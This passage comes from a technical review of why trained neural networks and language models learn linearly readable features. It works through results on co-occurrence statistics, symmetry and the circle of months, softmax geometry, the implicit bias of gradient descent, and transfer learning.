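Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to name the shape of an object in computer-generated scenes. A linear readout of the object's size reached a correlation of 0.99 with the true size, compared with 0.21 from the raw pixels. The theorem may not explain this result, because it requires every latent factor to affect the class probabilities, and size needn't affect shape. They also didn't compare against an untrained network in this experiment. They did so on real photographs, where the untrained network was enough to tell whether a picture was unusually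 dark or bright.

For language models, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, assume that discrete hidden concepts generate both the context and the next token, which are independent once the concepts are known. They argue that

f(x) ≈ A·[log p(c|x)] + b,

where the bracket lists the log probability of every combination of concepts c given the text. A linear probe could then recover a concept's log odds.

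The argument needs diverse tokens and text that almost determines the concepts. It also needs switching between the tokens used in the proof to barely change either p(c|y), the concept probabilities given the token alone, or p(c|x,y), the concept probabilities given the text and the token. Taken literally, this last requirement works against the conclusion. By Bayes' rule, if p(c|x,y) hardly depends on which of these tokens comes next, the tokens' relative probabilities hardly depend on the concepts. Training on those tokens would then provide little information about the concepts. The matrix A is also built from the differences in p(c|y), so the condition that shrinks the error shrinks the useful term too.

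The experiments are consistent with the formula but are a weak test of it. Liu and colleagues used 27 binary concepts and, for each one, pairs of examples that differed only in that concept. In Llama 2 and Pythia models, the linear classifier for each concept aligned with the difference in features between that concept's paired examples, and much less with the differences for other concepts. The test is weak because a classifier fitted to those same examples would tend to align this way whether or not the formula held.

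### What the token vectors encode

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, allows for imperfect prediction. The main result is about the token vectors g(v) in the head, and it links the distance between two tokens' vectors to how differently the tokens are used. Let P_v be the distribution of contexts in which token v appears. Wang compares two such distributions by their Hellinger distance H, where

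H² = 1 − Σ √(P_u(x) P_v(x)), summing over all contexts x.

H is 0 if the tokens appear in exactly the same contexts with the same frequencies, and 1 if they never share a context. Let D be the distance between their vectors, ε the average KL divergence of the predictions, and p_min the frequency of the rarer of the two tokens. Wang proves that

√(1 − exp(−b²D²/8)) − r ≤ H ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²D²/8)) + r, where r = √(ε/p_min).

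The constants b and B depend on how much the encoder's output varies in different directions. If prediction is perfect and b is above zero, two tokens have the same vector exactly when they occur in the same contexts.

The proof has three main steps:

1. The chain rule splits ε into the error in the tokens' overall frequencies and the error in each token's context distribution, weighted by the token's frequency. If ε is small, the context distributions that the model implies must be accurate for common tokens.
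2. With a softmax head, the model's context distribution for token v is proportional to exp(g(v)·f(x)) times a factor that is the same for all tokens. For distributions of this form, the Hellinger distance depends on D in the way that the two exponential terms describe.
3. The term r covers the gap between the model's context distributions and the true ones.

Hellinger distances never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative when r is above 1. For a token that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the text, the bound can be informative only if ε is below 0.0001 nats. Multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix and adjusting the token vectors to compensate leaves all predictions unchanged, but can change which tokens are close together. The bound still holds, with different values of b and B.

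Wang also bounds the error of a linear probe on f(x). Suppose the task is to decide whether the next token names a place. After "traveled to", a good model gives high probability to many place names, and their total probability is evidence for the label. If those tokens have similar vectors, the logarithm of this evidence is roughly linear in f(x). The probe's error rate exceeds the best possible rate by at most

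C₁ · (C₂/n + 2ε/ρ + R⁴M⁴/16 + C₃δ)^((β+1)/(β+2)).

The terms in the large bracket have separate sources:

- C₂/n is the cost of fitting the probe to only n labelled examples.
- 2ε/ρ comes from errors in the token probabilities, where ρ is the least total evidence that any context provides.
- R⁴M⁴/16 grows with R, the spread of the vectors among tokens that favour the same class. M is the largest size of f(x).
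- C₃δ measures how badly the evidence matches the true label probabilities.

β is larger when fewer inputs are nearly tied between classes. As β approaches zero, the exponent approaches 1/2, matching the square root in Saunshi and colleagues' bound. The δ term plays much the same role as their τ, since both are small only if the plausible next tokens reveal the label.

Wang tested these ideas on an artificial language with 48 tokens in 16 groups of three. Tokens in a group were interchangeable, and each token depended on the previous three. Wang trained small transformers on 500,000 examples without group labels. Across the 120 pairs of groups, the distance between the groups' average vectors had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.79 with the squared Hellinger distance between their contexts. The correlation depended strongly on how accurate the predictions were.

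This is a clear result, but the bounds don't explain it. Training recovered much more structure than they guaranteed. The average token frequency was 1/48, or about 0.021, and even the best network had an ε of about 0.074, so r is about 1.9 for two tokens of average frequency. The linear-probe bound didn't apply either, because it requires ε to be smaller than the frequency of the rarest token.

### Equal losses, different features

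The proof that optimal encoders match requires the models to assign exactly equal probabilities, which real networks never do. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that the encoders may not match at all when the models are only close to optimal.

For example, consider a network with two-dimensional features that has to label pictures as cat, dog, truck or ship, where each picture has one correct label. In Model 1, the four head vectors have length ρ and are spaced 90 degrees apart around a circle, in the order cat, dog, truck, ship. The encoder maps each picture to a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as the correct label's head vector. Model 2 is the same except that the order is cat, truck, dog, ship.

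For each picture, both models give the correct label a logit of ρ, its neighbours 0 and the opposite label −ρ. They have the same loss, 2·log(1 + e^(−ρ)), which is below 0.0001 nats at ρ = 10. As ρ grows, the loss and the KL divergence between the models both approach zero. But their features don't change with ρ, and no linear map turns one model's features into the other's. A lack of diversity doesn't cause this mismatch, because there are more than enough labels for two dimensions.

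The difference matters for transfer when the downstream task is, for example, to tell animals from vehicles. In model 1, a straight line separates cats and dogs from trucks and ships. In model 2, the animals are on opposite sides of the circle with the vehicles between them, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four classes right. The task is still natural, because adding the probabilities of cat and dog solves it with either model's outputs. Low loss guarantees those outputs, but not features that a linear probe can use. Wang's linear-probe bound doesn't rule out model 2, because the bound requires the tokens that favour a class to share contexts, and here no picture is both a cat and a dog.

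The gap arises because the matching proof uses log probabilities, including those of very unlikely answers. If one model gives an answer a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, their log probabilities differ by 6.9 nats, but the difference adds less than 0.00001 nats to the KL divergence. In the paper's simulation, lengthening the head vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the average canonical correlation between the two sets of features, which would be 1 if a linear map related them exactly, stayed at or below 0.001.

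Something similar happened in two image classifiers with two-dimensional features, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In one network, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other they lay between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the canonical correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the networks' predictions was about 1.1 nats, so they weren't close to optimal or to each other. Two dimensions also leave far less room to arrange the classes than the hundreds or thousands in ordinary networks.

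The paper restores the guarantee with a stricter measure, the log-likelihood variance distance. For each answer y, it compares the models through

√Var[ log p(y|x)/s(y) − log p′(y|x)/s′(y) ], with the variance taken over inputs x.

Here s(y) is the standard deviation, across inputs, of log p(y|x) minus the log probability of a fixed reference answer, and s′(y) is the same quantity for the other model. The full distance takes the largest such value, together with similar comparisons across answers and a small penalty for differences in scale. Unlikely answers therefore count as much as likely ones. If the distance is d and the features have M dimensions, a measure of the dissimilarity between the two models' features is at most 2Md. In the simulation, this distance stayed at about 1.32 as the KL divergence approached zero, so it still reflected the difference between the models.

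The dissimilarity measure can't usefully exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when d is below 1/(2M). For a model with 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.00012. The CIFAR-10 networks were much too far apart for the bound to apply. Cross-entropy training minimises the KL divergence rather than d, so the loss itself doesn't force d to be small. In a small test on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other in both d and their features, which suggests that something besides the loss was involved.

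### The assumptions that carry the weight

| Result | What a linear readout uses | Assumptions that carry the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Natural tasks | Output probabilities | Next-word probabilities solve the task with moderate weights |
| Hidden Markov text | Output probabilities | Exact predictions, and hidden states with linearly independent token probabilities |
| Conditional independence | Predicted part of the input | The label explains nearly all the dependence between the parts, and the class averages are linearly independent |
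| Matching encoders | Features | Exactly equal predictions, and answers diverse enough for the dimensions |
| Latent factors from labels | Features | An exact optimum, and latent factors that cluster around diverse class directions |
| Log probabilities of concepts | Features | Exact predictions, and text that nearly determines the concepts while the chosen tokens barely distinguish them |
| Linear-probe bound | Features | Very low loss, and tokens that favour the same class, share contexts and reveal the label |

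None of these results covers the second bit in the three-bit example. When the training label is b₁, the output probabilities don't depend on b₂, so predicting b₂ isn't a natural task. The average of b₁ is the same whether b₂ is +1 or −1, so the class averages aren't independent. There are also only two possible answers, which is too few for three dimensions. If a trained network still represents b₂, these theorems can't explain why.

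## Why can simple linear probes read the learned features?

A linear probe can read a property only if the property corresponds to a direction in the representation. Training could instead store properties in a form that linear probes can't read, as the XOR encoder did with one of the three bits it kept. It usually doesn't, and much of the reason seems to be statistical. A property that affects how often many different words appear together tends to become one of the directions along which the representation varies most. The mathematics is clearest for word embeddings, which are much simpler than transformers, and part of it also applies to next-token prediction.

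### Word embeddings and co-occurrence

A word embedding is a vector that stands for a word wherever it appears. word2vec, a method from 2013, learns these vectors from pairs of nearby words. Let P_ij be the probability that such a pair consists of words i and j, and let P_i be the overall probability of word i. If words appeared independently of each other, P_ij would equal P_iP_j. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how far a pair departs from this:

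PMI(i,j) = log [P_ij / (P_iP_j)].

Pointwise mutual information is positive for words that appear together more often than they would by chance, and its average over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs, is the mutual information between neighbouring words.

word2vec adjusts the inner product s = w_i·w_j so that it is high for pairs from real text and low for random pairs. In its simplest form, the loss for one pair of words is

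P_ij log(1 + e^(−s)) + P_iP_j log(1 + e^s).

Setting the derivative to zero gives s = PMI(i,j), as Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014. The vectors can only approximate this equality across all pairs, because they have far fewer dimensions than the tens of thousands of words in a vocabulary.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which approximation it finds for a slightly simplified loss. They replaced each logarithm with the first terms of its Taylor series around s = 0. The best inner product for a pair then becomes

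M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / [½(P_ij + P_iP_j)].

For a pair that co-occurs twice as often as chance, M is 0.67 and the PMI is 0.69. For a pair that never co-occurs, the PMI is minus infinity but M is only −2, so such pairs can't dominate the fit.

With suitable weights on the pairs, the total loss is proportional to the squared difference between the matrix of inner products and M, plus a constant. An eigenvector φ of M is a list of numbers, one per word, that M only rescales, so Mφ = λφ. The best fit in d dimensions uses the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues λ, and word i's coordinate along the kth direction is √λ_k · φ_k(i). Embeddings trained this way on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia did about as well as word2vec on standard tests, and their largest directions corresponded to recognisable topics.

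A linear probe on these embeddings computes a weighted sum of the coordinates. It can therefore read a property if and only if the property, written as one number per word, is a weighted sum of the top eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix.

### Why the months form a circle

For some groups of words, the eigenvectors follow from a symmetry. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that how strongly two months are associated depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January and March, which are two months apart, are about as strongly associated as June and August. Counts from Wikipedia fit this pattern well.

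Number the months from 0 to 11, and let C(a) be the entry of M for two months that are a months apart. Each row of the 12-by-12 block for the months is the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves. To see why, take a wave that completes n cycles a year, v(m) = cos(2πnm/12), and multiply it by the matrix. Entry m of the result is

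Σ C(a) cos(2πn(m + a)/12), summing over all twelve intervals a.

The cosine of a sum splits into a product of cosines minus a product of sines. The sine terms cancel because C(a) = C(−a), which leaves

λ_n cos(2πnm/12), where λ_n = Σ C(a) cos(2πna/12).

Applying the matrix to the cosine wave only multiplies the wave by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave of the same frequency is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue, so the two directions have the same scale. For one cycle a year, they place month m at the coordinates cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), times a common factor, so the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order.

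The circle is easy to see only if the slowest wave is also the largest. In Wikipedia, the association between months fades roughly exponentially with the interval, in proportion to exp(−Δx/σ), where Δx is the interval on a scale that gives the whole year a length of 2. For many equally spaced points, the squared size of the wave with n cycles is then

a_n² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²).

When σ = 0.5, for example, the association falls by a factor of about 2.7 over three months. The numerator is 1, and the denominators for the first three frequencies are about 3.47, 10.87 and 23.21.

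| Cycles per year | a_n², many points | a_n², exactly twelve points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The once-a-year pair of waves accounts for more than half of the variance among the months, so plotting the months along the two directions of largest variance shows a circle. The next wave bends the circle out of its plane into a saddle, a shape that earlier researchers had reported.

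### Language models and the reading of dates

The same shapes appear in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters. When Karkada and colleagues gave it the words "The month of the year is" followed by each month, the residual-stream vectors formed a circle. The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 formed an open, rippled curve, as the theory predicts for a sequence that doesn't wrap around. For the 48 contiguous US states, the team calculated the eigenvectors of a hypothetical matrix in which the co-occurrence of two states depends only on the distance between them. These eigenvectors vary slowly across the map and look similar to the largest directions in word embeddings, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma.

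These comparisons are mostly visual. The Gemma comparison leaves out the largest direction for the states because that direction mainly recorded whether a state's name took two tokens, as "New York" does. The theory correctly predicts the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute sizes, because the simple version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative ones as positive ones.

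The waves explain why a linear probe can read a year as a number, which researchers had already found in language models. The probe has to build a straight line out of waves. On a scale from −1 to 1 that wraps around at the ends, the line is

x = (2/π) [sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …].

The sine with n cycles accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the line's variance. The first accounts for 61%, the second for 15% and the third for 7%, so three sines recover 83%. Slow waves are the largest directions in the embeddings, so a probe that uses only a few of them can give a rough date. Each faster wave makes the date more precise. The proof shows that the squared error falls at least as fast as one over the number of directions, but it assumes a scale that wraps around, and historical time doesn't.

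Karkada and colleagues checked this on Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, fitting the probe to 60 randomly chosen years. The error on those years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the other years rose sharply when the probe used 60 directions, because it could then fit any 60 labels perfectly. Penalizing large probe weights removed this spike.

### Removing the months' co-occurrences

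The circle of months does not come only from text that mentions two months together, because it remains when those co-occurrences are removed from the statistics. Karkada and colleagues describe the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur. In practice, they set P_ij equal to P_iP_j for every pair of months, which turned the whole 12-by-12 block of M into zeros. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the deleted co-occurrence pattern.

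Other words had supplied the missing information. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that the time of year t changes how common each word is:

P(i|t) = P_i [1 + g(t − t_i)],

where t_i is the word's peak season and g is largest at zero. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_iP_j [1 + K(t_i − t_j)],

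where K depends only on g. The circulant pattern now covers every seasonal word, not just the months. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of such words, while the edit changes only 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the edit barely affects the top eigenvectors.

This result requires a limit on dimensions. If the embeddings had as many dimensions as there are words, they could reproduce the zeros too. With only 1,000 dimensions, the best fit keeps patterns that many words share, and those patterns restore the similarities between the months. In a smaller version of the test, ten seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

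This test is stronger evidence than the resemblance between plots, because the team changed the statistics and measured the effect on the features. But the team tested word embeddings and didn't retrain a language model on edited text. For language models, the evidence that co-occurrence matters is correlational. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied types of fact that link a subject to an object, such as a country to its capital, and tested whether a linear map could take the subject's representation to the object in GPT-J and two OLMo models. Good linear maps were much more common for types of fact whose subjects and objects often co-occurred in the training data. Above a certain frequency, a good map was very likely even early in training.

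### From word pairs to next tokens

A language model predicts a token from a whole context, so the relevant matrix has a row for each token and a column for each context. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) put a 1 wherever the token follows the context at least once in the training data and a 0 everywhere else, then subtract each column's average. They use the singular value decomposition, which extends the idea of eigenvectors to matrices that aren't square. It breaks the matrix into pairs of directions, one across tokens and one across contexts, and gives each pair a singular value that measures how much the pair contributes to the matrix.

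The exact frequencies drop out because a softmax can give an impossible token zero probability only if its logit is infinitely far below those of the possible tokens. The logits therefore keep growing during long training, and the part that grows depends only on which tokens are possible. Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that the token vectors g(y) and the context vectors f(x) eventually align with the singular directions of the matrix. The proof covers only symmetric cases, but experiments support the claim in others.

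Suppose there are four tokens, dog, trout, oak and tulip. The context "An organism that can move is a" allows dog and trout, and "An organism that has leaves is a" allows oak and tulip. Four other contexts, such as "An organism that barks is a", each allow a different one of the four. After centring, the column for "can move" is (½, ½, −½, −½), the column for "has leaves" is its negative, and the column for "barks" is (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼). The largest singular value is √3, and its direction across tokens is (½, ½, −½, −½), which separates animals from plants. The other two singular values are both 1, and their directions can separate dog from trout and oak from tulip. Although the data contain no "animal" label, the animal-plant direction has the largest singular value because one context allows exactly the animals and another allows exactly the plants.

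On real text, individual directions were often hard to interpret, but combinations of them picked out recognisable groups of words. Zhao and Thrampoulidis took 1,000 common words and 10,000 contexts from each of two collections, children's stories and Wikipedia articles, and grouped the words by their signs on the top five to seven directions. The groups included past-tense verbs and proper names in the stories, and months and numbers in the Wikipedia text. A linear probe can also combine several directions, so it doesn't need any single one to be meaningful.

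They also found meaningful groups in GPT-2, but used the singular directions of its token vectors because the full context-token matrix was too large to build and factorise. The result therefore shows that the largest of these directions carry meaning, but not that they come from the context-token matrix.

The matrix of ones and zeros does not record how often a context occurs or how much a distinction would improve prediction. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (ICML 2026) accounts for both. It assumes a fixed set of interactions, or combinations of input properties, and a bottleneck with too few dimensions to keep all of them. Under these assumptions, cross-entropy training favours directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, where the directions are perpendicular, a direction's priority depends on its frequency multiplied by its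 usefulness, so a direction that is ten times rarer must be ten times more useful to have the same priority.

When features overlap, as real ones do, the law picks out a subspace rather than ranking them one by one. It does this after whitening, a rescaling that removes the correlations between directions. The paper reports that the directions picked out by the theory were the easiest for linear probes to read in synthetic data, small trained transformers and pre-trained language models. This would explain why probes succeed at some properties and fail at others. But the theory gives no reason for a network to keep the second bit in the three-bit example, because that bit is useless for predicting the label.

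### What the softmax and gradient descent each contribute

Singular directions explain which distinctions are large, but a linear probe also needs a distinction to look the same in different settings. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, examine why this might happen. They model text with hidden yes-or-no concepts such as royalty and gender. Each token stands for one combination of concepts, and a context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next word could be "king" or "queen". They call a concept linear if switching it always moves the vector in the same direction, so that g(king) − g(queen) is parallel to g(man) − g(woman).

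The softmax makes these differences match for contexts that leave gender open. As in the proof that optimal encoders must match, the denominator cancels:

log [p(king|x)/p(queen|x)] = (g(king) − g(queen))·f(x).

Suppose that in every such context the model favours the male word by 60 to 40, for both pairs of words. The left side is then log 1.5, or about 0.41, for both pairs, so

[(g(king) − g(queen)) − (g(man) − g(woman))]·f(x) = 0.

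The two differences can therefore disagree only in directions perpendicular to all of these context vectors. This argument uses only the model's probabilities, so it applies however the model was trained. Its weakness is that it assumes constant odds. That holds if gender is independent of every other concept, but real concepts are rarely independent.

Gradient descent matters for contexts that settle the question of gender. If the text says that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have a probability near zero, and the difference between the two logits has to keep growing. Many directions of g(king) − g(queen) would allow this. Write Δ for the difference between two token vectors, and f₁ and f₀ for the vectors of contexts that settle gender as male and female. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the loss for each pair of tokens:

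exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀).

On a loss of this form, gradient descent is known to turn Δ towards the direction that separates f₁ from f₀ by the widest margin. That direction depends on the two contexts and not on the pair of tokens, so the differences for king and queen, man and woman, and all other such pairs become parallel. If the context vectors are also trained, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the token differences line up with f₁ − f₀ as well. This part of the argument doesn't depend on constant odds, but it covers only one concept at a time and a simplified piece of the full loss.

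Jiang and colleagues tested the model with three to seven concepts linked by random dependencies, so the odds were generally not constant. Differences between token vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to nearly 1, where 1 means exactly parallel. This fits the argument about gradient descent. But the other optimisers they report, such as Adam, also follow gradients, so the simulations can't show how much alignment would occur without gradient-based training. In Llama 2, differences for the same concept were only partly aligned, and those for separate concepts were nearly perpendicular.

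### Why the alignment is incomplete

The theorem about gradient descent predicts perfect alignment in the limit, but the alignment in Llama 2 is only partial. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) found an explanation in a linear network with one hidden layer, using inputs that vary in shape and colour. The alignment α is the cosine between the vector that turns a red circle into a red square and the vector that turns a blue circle into a blue square.

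Alignment falls short of 1 when part of the representation depends on the combination of shape and colour, which amounts to their XOR. Let ν_x be the strength of this combined part relative to the shape part in the inputs, and let ν_y be the same ratio in the targets. With squared-error loss and a readout that is always at its optimum, α ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_xν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_xν_y)).

α reaches 1 if the inputs or the targets contain no combined part, as when labels name shape and colour separately. A next-token target is a single token drawn from many possible ones, and Yang and colleagues point out that the noise from this draw can keep ν_y well above zero.

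Incomplete alignment makes probes less reliable in new settings. Suppose a probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red shapes. Both ratios are 1/3, so α is 0.5. If the probe's error rate on blue shapes would be 2% with perfect alignment, the paper's approximation puts it at about 15% when α is 0.5. A high score on familiar examples therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe's direction will work on new ones.

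A proof for very wide networks shows that two kinds of activation function weaken alignment further. Yang and colleagues tested this in Gemma 4 E2B using word pairs, such as "man" and "hombre", from 18 pairs of languages. When they removed the activation function from the last feedforward network, alignment rose for all 18. Probe accuracy on new examples improved or stayed the same for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

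### Context, word order and middle layers

Pairwise statistics can't explain everything that probes read. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same pairs of words, so only counting which words appear near each other doesn't reveal who bit whom. The colour of an Othello piece likewise depends on the whole sequence of moves.

The word "May" shows that context matters as well as pairwise statistics. Its embedding lies off the circle of months because "may" is also a common verb. In Gemma 2 2B, this distortion remains through all the layers when the prompt is just the name of a month, but fades from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that the word is a month. The theory of word embeddings predicts the circle but not this correction, which Karkada and colleagues leave as an open problem.

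Theories of next-token prediction include contexts, but they idealise the encoder. Zhao and Thrampoulidis give every context its own freely adjustable vector and assume that these vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, whereas real language models usually have far fewer. Jiang and colleagues also use a look-up table of vectors. A real encoder computes the vectors for all contexts with the same weights, and this affects which features it learns.

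The difference is clearest for contexts that allow the same next tokens. In the 2025 thesis *The implicit geometry of language*, Zhao proves that the vectors for these contexts collapse to a single direction in the idealised model. In the Random-Random-XOR process, either value of the first bit allows the same next tokens, so the idealised model would stop distinguishing the two values by direction. This is compatible with the final layer of Shai and colleagues' transformer, but not with all its layers taken together, which kept the belief states apart. Neither pre-caching nor circuit sharing can occur in a look-up table, because the losses on later tokens can't shape an earlier vector and contexts share no weights.

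*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the same mismatch among the field's open problems. The theory of the softmax explains linear structure in the final layer, but experiments consistently find stronger linear structure in the middle layers. *The Weight Gram Matrix Captures Sequential Feature Linearization* (2026) argues that successive layers bring the representation closer to being linear in the training target. That could explain why the target becomes easier to read with depth, but not why other properties are often easiest to read in the middle layers.

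One possible reason is that most layers begin with a linear function, so the next layer can directly use a feature stored as a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offers this as an intuition, not a proof. This explanation would apply to every layer, including those far from the softmax, but it shows only why a linear format is convenient for features that later layers use.

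## Which features does gradient descent learn first, and do they transfer?

The statistics of the data determine which patterns are large. Many networks fit the same data equally well, though, and the training procedure determines which one we get. Gradient descent tends to first learn the patterns that reduce the loss fastest. The resulting features help with a new task if it depends on the same directions in the input. Both claims have been proved for simple networks, but they have important exceptions.

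### One classifier out of many

Implicit bias is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier predicts b₁ from the three bits in the earlier example, using the score w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃. If w₁ > |w₂| + |w₃|, the score has the right sign on all eight inputs, and scaling up the weights brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Infinitely many weight vectors meet this condition, including (5, 1, 1) and (5, 2, −1).

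In the limit, gradient descent still makes the weights point along (1, 0, 0). Once the weights are large, the loss on an input is roughly exp(−m), where m is the score times the correct label, so the inputs with the smallest m dominate the gradient. If w₂ is positive, these are inputs on which b₂ disagrees with b₁, and they push w₂ down. The direction (1, 0, 0) has the widest margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest input. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin classifier on any data that a linear classifier can separate.

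Next-token prediction needs its own version of this result, because one context can have several correct continuations. After "She is excellent at her role as a", the training text may continue with "doctor" or "lawyer", but not with "run". *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyses gradient descent on the head alone, with the context vectors f(x) frozen. The head's weights split into two parts. One part settles at finite values that reproduce the odds of the tokens that occur. If "doctor" is three times as common as "lawyer", their logits end up log 3 (about 1.10) apart. The other part keeps growing in the direction that gives the widest margin between the tokens that follow each context and those that never do.

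The proof assumes that the head can match every frequency in the data. Having more dimensions than distinct contexts would normally guarantee this, but language models have far fewer dimensions than contexts. The theorem also takes the features as given, so it identifies which head training finds, but not which encoder.

### Why strong patterns come first

A network needs at least two trainable layers to learn its own features. The simplest case is a linear network that computes W₂W₁x and is trained on squared error. Suppose the input coordinates are uncorrelated and each have variance one. The singular value decomposition then splits the correlations between inputs and targets into modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a singular value s that measures its strength.

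If the starting weights line up with these modes, each mode develops separately. Let the first layer pass the mode on with weight p and the second layer with weight q, so that the network's response to it is a = pq. Gradient descent with small steps gives

dp/dt = q(s − pq)/τ and dq/dt = p(s − pq)/τ,

where τ is one over the learning rate. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal. Then a = p², and

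da/dt = 2p · dp/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ.

A mode therefore grows in proportion to its own size. It starts out tiny, grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, and levels off at s. From a starting value a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

which reaches half its final size at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With a₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 is half learned after about 1.04τ and a mode of strength 1 after about 3.45τ. At time 2τ, the network has learned more than 99.9% of the strong mode and about 5% of the weak one.

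This order comes from multiplying two layers of small weights. With a single layer, the equation would be da/dt = (s − a)/τ, and every mode would reach half its final value after 0.69τ. Larger starting weights also weaken the effect. With a₀ = 0.1, the two times are 0.46τ and 1.10τ.

The four organisms from the previous section show why broad distinctions tend to come first. Their animal–plant direction had a singular value of √3, compared with 1 for the finer distinctions. A linear network trained on those six contexts, with the same a₀, would be halfway to learning the animal–plant distinction after about 2.15τ and the dog–trout distinction after 3.45τ.

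A network that has so far learned only the strongest modes responds to only a few directions in the input, so its weight matrices have approximately low rank. If the data fully determine the function, long training eventually reaches it, as any other method would. The bias toward low rank therefore matters most when training stops early or when more than one function fits the data.

Saxe and colleagues solved these equations in 2013. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*, compared the solution with networks that start from random weights. Networks with one hidden layer followed the solution with a slight delay, and deeper ones with a longer delay. Networks with a leaky ReLU activation also learned in stages but began to overfit sooner.

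Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, extend this picture to other two-layer networks with small starting weights. They divide the neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose outputs are still too small to affect the prediction. Each dormant neuron turns towards a direction in which its output correlates with the remaining error:

utility = E[neuron's output · remaining error].

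In Kunin and colleagues' theory, a neuron with higher utility grows faster. When one becomes large enough to affect the network's output, the loss drops suddenly, the active neurons readjust, and the dormant ones start again on the remaining error. The theory correctly predicts that networks trained on modular addition (addition on a clock face) learn the waves in the target function in order of size, largest first. The proof that this procedure matches gradient descent covers only a very simple kind of linear network, and the evidence for other networks is experimental.

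### Transfer through shared input directions

Lampinen and Ganguli also worked out when one task helps another. They trained linear networks on two noisy tasks at once, with shared inputs and separate outputs, and compared the lowest test error on task A with the error after training on A alone. The benefit depends on the strengths of the modes and on how well the tasks' input directions line up, but not on the output directions.

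The case with one mode per task shows why. If both modes read the same input direction v, then joining the two sets of outputs produces a single mode along v, with strength

√(s_A² + s_B²).

A weak task can therefore benefit from being trained alongside a strong one. If the input directions are perpendicular, the joint network has two separate modes, and task B doesn't strengthen task A's mode. The output directions don't matter because each task has its own outputs.

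Lampinen and Ganguli trained networks on tasks with 100 inputs and 50 outputs, and measured each task's strength relative to the noise. At strength 0.84, the noise hid the task and a network couldn't learn it alone, but it could if it also learned a second task with a similar input direction. At strength 3, a well-aligned second task helped and a poorly aligned one did harm. At strength 100, the second task made little difference. These networks learned both tasks together, so the result doesn't cover pre-training followed by reuse. A proof that does cover reuse has a similar condition.

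### Lazy training and feature learning

The results so far need small starting weights. With very large starting weights, or in extremely wide networks with a certain scaling, a network can fit its data while each weight barely moves. Its output is then close to

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀),

where w₀ is the starting weights and ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. This is a linear model whose inputs are the gradients ∇f(x; w₀), and those depend only on the random start. Researchers call this the lazy regime, and they speak of feature learning when the internal features change substantially.

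A lazy network can predict well, but pre-training leaves its encoder almost unchanged, so the encoder is no better than a random encoder for a second task. Networks that learn features usually also predict better than lazy ones. In one comparison on CIFAR-10 images, a deep network trained with SGD and modern regularisation was more than 20 percentage points more accurate than the lazy approximation.

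The three-bit example shows how the two regimes treat a bit that the label doesn't need. Take a linear network with 100 hidden neurons, whose hidden vector is

h = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + c₃b₃,

and whose output is w·h. With squared error and b₁ as the target, gradient descent moves c₂ by a multiple of −(w·c₂)w. It can therefore change c₂ only along w, the one direction the head reads, and leaves the other 99 directions alone. The second bit survives at close to its original size.

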